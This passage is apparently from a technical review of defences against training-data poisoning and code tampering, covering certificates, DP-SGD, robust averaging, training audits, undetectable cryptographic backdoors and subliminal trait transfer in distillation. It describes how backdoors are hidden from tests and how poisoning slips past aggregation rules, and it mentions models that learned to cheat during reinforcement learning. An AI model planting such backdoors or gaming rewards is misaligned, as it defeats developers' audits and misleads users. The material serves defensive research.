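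Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would need at least 249 changes, about 0.5% of the data, to make the models choose a different valid tool call. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. The main results don't include a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. An answer took 150 seconds on one GPU, versus 0.3 seconds for one model, although running the copies in parallel would remove the delay.

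Guarantees of stability were much weaker. In a test with 20 models trained on preference data, the basic method could guarantee that an average of six tokens would stay the same after one change, and half a token after nine. The vote still helped against a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data. In one of the worst cases, it cut the attack's success rate from 49% to 6%. No certificate could cover this attack, because that much poison would almost certainly reach all 20 models.

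These certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained weights, so a backdoor in those weights could corrupt all 500 votes. Extending the guarantee to pretraining would require training 500 models from scratch, each on 0.2% of the text.

### Limiting each example's effect on the update

Another approach keeps one model and limits how far any example can move it. Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced the method, called DP-SGD, in 2016 to protect private data. It calculates a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example in the batch, shrinks any that is longer than a limit $S$, and adds random noise to the sum:

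$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{m'}\left(\sum_{i \in B} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 S^2)\right)$$

Clipping shrinks any gradient above a set limit, which stops one extreme example from dominating a step. In the worked example with the poisoned pair (3, −6), a limit of 6 on each pair's gradient raises the final $w$ from 0.43 to 1.79, the same value as with the Huber loss. Clipping also slows the learning of a backdoor. In the model with a trigger input, ten passes over one poisoned pair moved $v$ to −7.8, but with a limit of 1 they would move it only to about −0.16.

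The noise hides whatever influence remains, and it makes a formal guarantee possible. Training $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $A$ of possible results,

$$P(M(D) \in A) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(M(D') \in A) + \delta$$

Suppose clean training would produce a certain harmful behaviour in one run out of 1,000. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is negligible, one poisoned example can raise that to at most 2.7 runs. Each further example multiplies the limit by about 2.7 again, so five examples could raise it to 148 runs. With seven, the limit exceeds 1,000 runs and the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The method therefore offers no formal protection against 250 poisoned documents, although it may still help in practice.

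Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested a mild version of gradient clipping with added noise on an ImageNet classifier. It stopped a backdoor from 1% poisoned data, and accuracy was 66%, compared with 69.1% for the starting model. The noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, so clipping probably provided most of the protection. Against their altered loss code, however, the backdoor still worked on 99% of triggered pictures, because the code added the attacker's loss to every batch and the harmful gradients were no longer rare.

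DP-SGD also takes longer. In tests by Prabhu and colleagues, one epoch for a small image network took 55 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for ordinary training. Clipping can also slow learning of the correct rule. With batches of one and a clipping limit of 1, the worked example needs at least 40 steps to get from 0 to 2. As with the penalty on weights, the effect is worst for correct but rare examples.

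### Averaging updates from many parties

In federated learning, the server can cap the size of each client's update and also replace the plain average with a rule that resists extreme values. Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a malicious one sends −20. The average is −3.2, while the median is 1.0. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, gives 0.97. Other rules pick the update that is closest to its neighbours.

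These rules work for the same reason that absolute error resisted a wrong label. They need most clients to be honest and the honest updates to be fairly similar. In 2019 Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg showed that malicious clients who stay within the normal spread of updates can still lower accuracy or plant a backdoor, even when the server uses such rules. An attacker has more room when the honest clients differ more.

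Honest clients with unusual data also lose influence. If a fifth hospital sends an update of 5 because its patients really are different, the median excludes it, as it excluded −20. Robust averaging can also conflict with privacy. Many federated systems use encryption that shows the server only the total, but a median requires the individual updates.

### Checking the code and the random numbers

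Neither certificates nor clipping protects against someone who changes the training code. A software test that checks the value of the loss may also miss the attack if it runs on an untrained model. In one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, the altered code saved computing time by adding a second loss only after the main loss had fallen below a threshold, so a test on an untrained model would have passed.

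One proposed defence checks the structure of the calculation at every training step. Training software records this structure as a computational graph, the chain of operations from the inputs to the loss, and uses it to calculate the gradient. Adding a second loss requires another pass through the model, which changes the graph. An expert would check and sign the correct graph once, and the software would compare the graph from every step with the signed copy.

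The defence assumes that the attacker can alter only the loss code, not the trusted graph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype but didn't report how often it caught attacks or how much it slowed training. The graph also ends at the loss, so the defence would not detect changes to the optimiser, such as the doubled steps alleged at ByteDance. In the worked example, a simple test could check that the first step takes $w$ from 0 to 0.93. The test would have to run on the machines used for training, because the altered files at ByteDance were allegedly on one of them.

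RNGGuard, a tool by Prabhu and colleagues, first searches a library's source code for every function that depends on the library's basic random number functions. While the program runs, RNGGuard's static mode replaces insecure generators and seeds with secure ones. Its dynamic mode also tests whether samples of 100 random values follow the right distribution.

| One epoch on CIFAR-10 | Without RNGGuard | Static mode | Dynamic mode |
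|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15 s | 22 s | 132 s |
| DP-SGD | 55 s | 16.5% longer | 571 s |

The paper reports a dynamic overhead of 650% with DP-SGD, but its times imply about 940%. Running the tests alongside training cut the time from 571 seconds to 374, and testing only every tenth sequence cut it to 108. In ordinary training, preparing the data took up to 98% of the time, so the overhead should be a smaller share for a large model whose training time goes mostly to the network itself.

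RNGGuard caught a tampered function that drew starting weights from the wrong distribution, but it is less clear how useful its warnings would be in practice. It warns when a result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so a sound generator would trigger about one false warning per hundred tests, and a long run makes thousands of tests. Its samples of 100 values are also small, since Dahiya and colleagues' weaker attacks showed up reliably only in sequences of more than about 100,000 bits. RNGGuard has not been tested against the published ordering or dropout attacks, most of which don't depend on a bad generator.

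Auditing the final privacy guarantee can't replace checking the random number generator directly. An auditing tool that Prabhu and colleagues tried found about as many violations with an insecure generator as with a secure one.

### Checking a whole run

An outside auditor may want to know whether a developer trained a model on the data it reported. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer hand over the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor tests whether these records are consistent with each other. Cryptographic proofs of the whole calculation are possible in principle but far too slow.

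The records could be false in a subtle way, because a dishonest developer could choose the starting weights or arrange the data so that innocent-looking records lead to the real model. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the random seed $s$ from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

$H$ is a cryptographic hash, which turns any input into a short code that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the input changes. The symbol $\circ$ joins the codes of the examples $d_1$ to $d_a$. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Altering one example gives a completely different order, so a developer can't design data for particular weights. The number $s_{\text{rand}}$ lets developers repeat an experiment with different seeds. It has only 32 bits, so it can take about 4.3 billion values, and the only way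 to find a useful one is to try them.

An auditor can test for faked checkpoints because models do slightly better on text they have just seen. At each checkpoint, the auditor compares the loss on a sample of the latest training data with the loss on held-out text. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, Choi and colleagues faked checkpoints by averaging real ones, and the fakes failed this test. With a 1% sample, the test adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. The advantage on recent text is smaller near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

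This test can't detect data that the developer left out of the records, because the auditor doesn't have that data. To detect the omission, the auditor has to recompute part of the run by training from one checkpoint on the reported data and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. In the worked example, honest training moves $w$ from 0.93 to 1.43 in its second step. If the developer secretly added the pair (3, −6) to that step, $w$ would move to 0.65 instead, and the auditor would find the difference by recomputing the step.

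Recomputing everything would take as much computation as the original run, so auditors have to choose which segments to recompute. If one of 18 segments is false, recomputing two at random finds it only 11% of the time. Unusually large changes in the weights help auditors decide where to look. Choi and colleagues detected undisclosed additions to one segment equal to 5% of its data for computer code, or 50% for web text. Their segments held about 490 million tokens, so 5% is roughly 25 million, while Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents contained only 420,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet spot inserted backdoors.

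Recomputing also can't detect faults in the recorded code. If the loss function contains the attacker's second loss and the auditor runs the same code, the weights will match, so someone still has to read the code. The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its data during training and the seed can't depend on data that don't exist yet. It also requires the developer to show its most valuable secrets to an auditor.

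### Why recomputed results differ

Two honest runs of the same code usually don't give identical weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first gives 1. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, and the small differences carry through the rest of training.

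Auditors therefore have to allow some gap between the recomputed weights and the reported ones. A limit that is too strict leads to false accusations, and one that is too loose can miss tampering. Choi and colleagues scale the allowed gap by how much the weights changed during the segment, but a suitable limit still depends on the hardware.

Later work tried to remove the differences. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh got identical weights from three types of Nvidia GPU by training at higher precision than needed, rounding the intermediate results and recording the rounding decisions that could have gone either way. Their models had up to 117 million parameters. In 2025 Arasu Arun and colleagues presented Verde, which sends the same job to several untrusted computing providers and guarantees a correct result if at least one is honest. If the providers disagree, a referee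 narrows the dispute down to a single operation and recalculates it. The accompanying software fixes the order of additions on all hardware, so honest providers get identical results. But the customer pays for the job at least twice, and comparing results won't reveal a backdoor that comes from the customer's own data, because honest providers will all reproduce it.

### Backdoors that no test of the model can find

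Inspecting the finished model would be much simpler, but in 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that this can fail completely when a customer outsources training to a malicious trainer. Their results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions and cover every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem.

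The first result works for any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The trainer adds a check that looks for a valid signature in the fine details of an input and changes the answer if it finds one. Only the trainer has the key needed to sign inputs, so a customer who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it differs from the original model. A customer who can read the model's structure might notice the check, as with the architectural backdoors described earlier.

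The second result covers a customer who has the architecture, all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler type of model, random Fourier features, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The trainer draws these numbers from a distribution that looks like the bell curve but has a regular pattern along one secret direction, then trains honestly on the customer's data. The trainer can later change the model's answer to almost any input by shifting the input slightly in the secret direction. Finding the pattern without the secret is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers use to design encryption that should resist quantum computers.

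No efficient test, including one for robustness, can distinguish the honest model from the backdoored one. An honest model that resists small changes to its inputs can therefore look identical, under these tests, to one that the trainer can fool at will.

The second proof doesn't cover the transformers behind current language models, and it doesn't show that real attackers hide backdoors this well. The procedure mentioned earlier for reading triggers from a model's weights can find ordinary ones. But the result gives a strong reason to check how a model was trained. In the second construction, the trainer tampered only with the random numbers. If those numbers had to come from a seed derived from the data, the trainer couldn't have inserted the pattern, and trying 4.3 billion seeds wouldn't produce it by chance.

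### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In 2024 Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan replied to the earlier result by showing that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the true rule is $y = 2x$ and the model follows it everywhere except at $x = 3$, where a backdoor makes it answer −6. The user wants the answer for 3 but doesn't trust the model there. The user picks a random number, say 4, and asks for the answers to 3 + 4 = 7 and to 4. The model gives 14 and 8, which differ by 6, the correct answer for 3. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the median protects against an occasional bad answer.

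The user never learns where the backdoor was. The method works against any backdoor, however well hidden, because it relies on the structure of the true rule and on the model being right for most inputs. The need for structure is also its main limit, since the proofs cover only rules close to linear or polynomial functions and some others with a suitable mathematical structure. They don't cover recognising a cat, for example, because adding a random photograph to a picture and subtracting the model's answers wouldn't show whether the picture contains a cat.

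For real networks, removal mostly means further training on trusted data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one such approach worked quite well but required more training and clean data, and that retraining is "not universally protective". Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper describes backdoors built to survive further gradient descent.

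### Where tested defences are missing

Several intervention points have no defence that anyone seems to have tested against the published attacks on them.

| Intervention point | Closest available defence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Certificates for fine-tuning and preference data | A certificate for a model pretrained on untrusted text |
| Loss code | Comparison with a trusted computational graph | Measured detection rates and overhead |
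| Optimiser code | Recomputing a segment with separately checked code | A test against an altered update rule |
| Data order | A seed derived from the data | A test against the reordering and reshuffling attacks |
| Dropout | RNGGuard's checks on random numbers | A test against dropout that chooses what to switch off |
| Data written by the model in reinforcement learning | Monitors that read the model's attempts | A way to prove which attempts and rewards shaped the weights |

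The gap for the optimiser is probably the easiest to close, because the update rule is short and a test can compare one step with a trusted calculation. The gap for pretraining data is much harder to close. A certificate needs many models that each learn well from a small part of the data, but developers use enormous datasets because their models don't learn well from small ones.

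## How far can the parts be treated separately?

A defender can work through the intervention points one at a time only if each part has effects that the others can't reproduce or cancel. This condition fails even in the one-weight model.

### Noise in the data as a penalty in the loss

On the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), the penalty $14w^2$ moved the best $w$ from 2 to 1. A designer can get the same result without touching the loss, by adding fresh random noise to the inputs every time the model sees them. If the noise averages zero and has variance $s^2$, each pair's expected squared error rises by $s^2w^2$, so the expected total is

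$$14(w-2)^2 + 3s^2w^2$$

With $s^2 = 14/3$, the second term is $14w^2$ and the best $w$ is 1, even though the loss code contains no explicit penalty.

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) extended this result to neural networks, showing that adding a little noise to the inputs acts like a penalty on the squared slope of the output with respect to each input. For $f(x) = wx$ the slope is $w$, so this is the penalty on the squared weight.

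The match for the linear model is exact only on average. If the software draws the noise once and reuses it, the result depends on the draw. For example, noise of 2, −1 and −1 on the three inputs gives $w = 1.57$.

For networks, input noise matches a penalty only under further conditions. Bishop assumes small noise, a large dataset and a network flexible enough to fit the average correct answer. He also drops a term that involves the curvature of the output because its value is nearly zero at the minimum. Its gradient may not be zero there, so the match can be inexact even when the noise is small. Take $f(x) = wx^2$, trained with squared error on a single example with input 1 and correct output 1. Gaussian input noise with variance 0.01 lowers the best $w$ from 1 to 0.953, while Bishop's penalty lowers it to 0.962, about four fifths of the reduction. The matching penalty also depends on the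 loss. For a yes-or-no classifier trained on the negative log-likelihood, it varies with the model's confidence.

### Shrinking weights under different optimisers

Designers can also shrink the weights directly at every step, which is called weight decay:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\theta - \epsilon\nabla J(\theta)$$

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proves that under plain SGD, decoupled weight decay takes the same steps as training with the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2\epsilon}\theta^\top\theta$ in the loss. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that the two already differ when SGD uses momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

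They can differ greatly with Adam. For example, the earlier model has a backdoor in the weight $v = -12$, which clean pairs never change. The table shows how many steps it takes to halve $v$ at a learning rate of 0.05.

| Method | Penalty $0.01v^2$, or decay of 0.1% a step | Ten times weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD, penalty in the loss | about 700 | about 7,000 |
| Adam, penalty in the loss | about 140 | about 140 |
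| Adam, direct decay | about 700 | about 7,000 |

Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. The only gradient for $v$ comes from the penalty, so the penalty's strength cancels out. When the training data produce large gradients for a weight, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by a large number, and the penalty hardly shrinks the weight. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that when an optimiser rescales the gradients of different weights by different amounts, no single strength of squared-weight penalty reproduces direct decay. A penalty with a different strength for each weight could do so if the rescaling stayed fixed, but Adam's changes at every step.

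Common software libraries caused confusion by implementing the penalty and calling it weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter's version of Adam with direct decay, AdamW, cut test error on image datasets by 15% relative to Adam with the penalty. It also let designers tune the learning rate and the decay strength much more independently. With the penalty, the best value of each setting depended on the other, so changing only one could make the results worse. How separately two settings can be tuned therefore depends partly on the algorithm's design.

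The optimiser's effect also depends on the architecture. In their share-price study, Cortesi and colleagues compared networks trained with Adam to networks trained with Muon. For the simplest type of network, the predictions of the two groups were 2.08 times as far apart as those of repeated runs with one optimiser, but for the transformer they were only 1.13 times as far apart.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

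In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported a behaviour that depends on the data and the starting weights together. They called it subliminal learning. It can occur during distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. Their main experiment went like this:

1. They gave a language model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love owls.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers.
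3. They filtered its answers to remove any reference to the trait.
4. They fine-tuned the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists and asked it for its favourite animal.

A student model trained on number lists written by a teacher model that preferred owls developed the same preference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, and when the teacher had acquired its preference through fine-tuning. It mostly disappeared when teacher and student started from different models. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later research found that capabilities and backdoors can pass between models in the same way. For example, in an experiment by Clarke and colleagues, number lists taught a model to answer in German.

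Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and 10,000 number lists for each dataset. They used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many weights it adds. Before training, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned wolves. After training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, the share depended strongly on the rank:

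| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

Subliminal learning vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A student model trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to transmit behaviour. But a test with the wrong system prompt would miss a nearly complete transfer.

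Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the teacher's instruction has almost the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Training on the teacher's output installs a similar vector in the student. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why the trait rarely passes from one model to another.

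Blank and colleagues also found that the trait passed with Adam but not with plain SGD, even when SGD reached a similarly low loss. A few weights with very large gradients dominated the SGD updates and drowned out the weak signal. This is not settled, because another team reported that the trait passes with SGD under suitable settings, though Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result. Blank and colleagues saw the effect in Llama 3.1, but Nief and colleagues did not.

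### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud, Le and colleagues also proved a result about a single training step. Suppose teacher and student both start at $\theta_0$, and the teacher's training has moved its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. The student takes one step to match the teacher's outputs on some inputs. Let $J$ be the matrix that shows how the outputs on those inputs change with each weight. With squared error, the student's step is $\epsilon J^\top J\Delta$, and its overlap with the teacher's own movement is

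$$\Delta^\top\!\left(\epsilon J^\top J\Delta\right) = \epsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that models with the same starting weights also have the same matrix $J$. The gap between the teacher's and the student's outputs is then approximately $J\Delta$, which comes only from the teacher's training. If the starting weights differ, the gap also reflects that difference, so closing the gap can move the student away from what the teacher learned.

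The earlier two-weight model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, shows this. A teacher that starts at (0, 0) and learns to output 5 for the input (1, 2) ends at the weights (1, 2). A student then trains only on the teacher's output of 1 for a different input, (1, 0). If the student also starts at (0, 0), it ends at (1, 0), and its output for (1, 2) rises from 0 to 1, towards the teacher's 5. If it starts at (4, 0), it also ends at (1, 0), but its output for (1, 2) falls from 4 to 1, away from the teacher's.

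The proof covers one step near the shared start. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that it doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned, especially after the teacher has moved far. Kitkana and Arora tested whether they do, using handwritten digits, in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on pictures of random noise.

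The student then read 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Across 100 runs, accuracy ranged from 26% to 76%. The student's update pointed slightly towards better digit reading on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before.

This would be a good defence if defenders knew which trait to remove, but they usually don't. Kitkana and Arora also tested a published remedy that doesn't need this knowledge. It keeps the student close to the original model early in training, then loosens that constraint. In their setup the student still reached 49%.

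Different starting weights don't fully protect the student either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the teacher was asked about a broad range of subjects. A student may also pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's favourite colour often made the student more likely to name a related colour, which a test for the teacher's colour would miss.

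### When the reward changes the data

In reinforcement learning the parts also affect each other during the run, because the model writes its own training data. OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization* warns that the formula programmers minimise in this kind of training is not a loss in the usual sense. The model generates each batch of examples with its current parameters, so after one update the batch no longer represents what the model would write. Lowering the formula's value further on the same batch can make the model worse.

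A designer who changes the reward therefore changes the later data too. In the earlier example, a reward model that overrated bad answers raised their share from 1% to 99.6%. Suppose the developer then corrects the reward so that bad answers score 0. About two out of three batches of 100 answers will now contain only bad answers. Since these all score 0, the batch doesn't change the model unless another term, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model, pulls it back. Correcting the reward doesn't bring back the lost sound answers, so the developer may have to return to earlier weights.

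In the experiments by Jose and Stastny, misalignment rose only in runs that learned to cheat, which suggests that the faulty tests did harm through the answers they rewarded. Earlier rounds of training also changed the effect of later ones. One of the prompts that permitted cheating worked unreliably after the model had trained on documents that presented cheating as acceptable, even though the prompt and the documents had the same message.

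### Tracing a behaviour to one part

Developers usually find out what a part does by changing it and keeping the others fixed. For subliminal learning, this method identifies three causes. The effect disappears when the number lists come from an ordinary copy of the model, which points to the data. It usually disappears with a different starting model, which points to the initialisation. In Blank and colleagues' tests, it also disappeared when SGD replaced Adam, which points to the optimiser. The behaviour needs all three, so it can't be divided among them. A result about one part therefore holds only for the settings of the other parts used in the test. For instance, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the learning rate.

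In other cases several changes can each produce the same model. All of these give $w = 1$ in the worked example:

| Change | Part |
|---|---|
| Add the penalty $14w^2$ to the summed loss | Loss |
| Add fresh noise with variance 14/3 to the inputs | Data, on average |
| Add the pair (3, −5/3) | Data |
| Shrink $w$ by 46.7% at each step, with a learning rate of 0.05 | Optimiser |
| Start at 0 and stop after one step, with a learning rate of 0.0536 | Optimiser |

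No test of the finished model can tell these cases apart, because they produce identical models. An investigator would need records of the training run. Training a real network on batches of clean pictures selected to imitate poisoned ones causes the same difficulty.

When changes to different parts can replace one another, guarding one part does little against an attacker who can reach another. An engineer who can't edit the loss, for example, can still change the weight decay. When a behaviour needs several parts together, blocking any one of them can be enough, but the defender has to know what to block. In subliminal learning, the number lists pass a content filter, the starting model is a clean public one and the loss is the ordinary one, so checking each part on its own finds nothing wrong. It is more useful to check the combination, by recording which model wrote the training data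 and whether the student shares that model's starting weights. Avoiding that combination has a drawback, though, because distillation often works better when the student starts from its teacher's weights.
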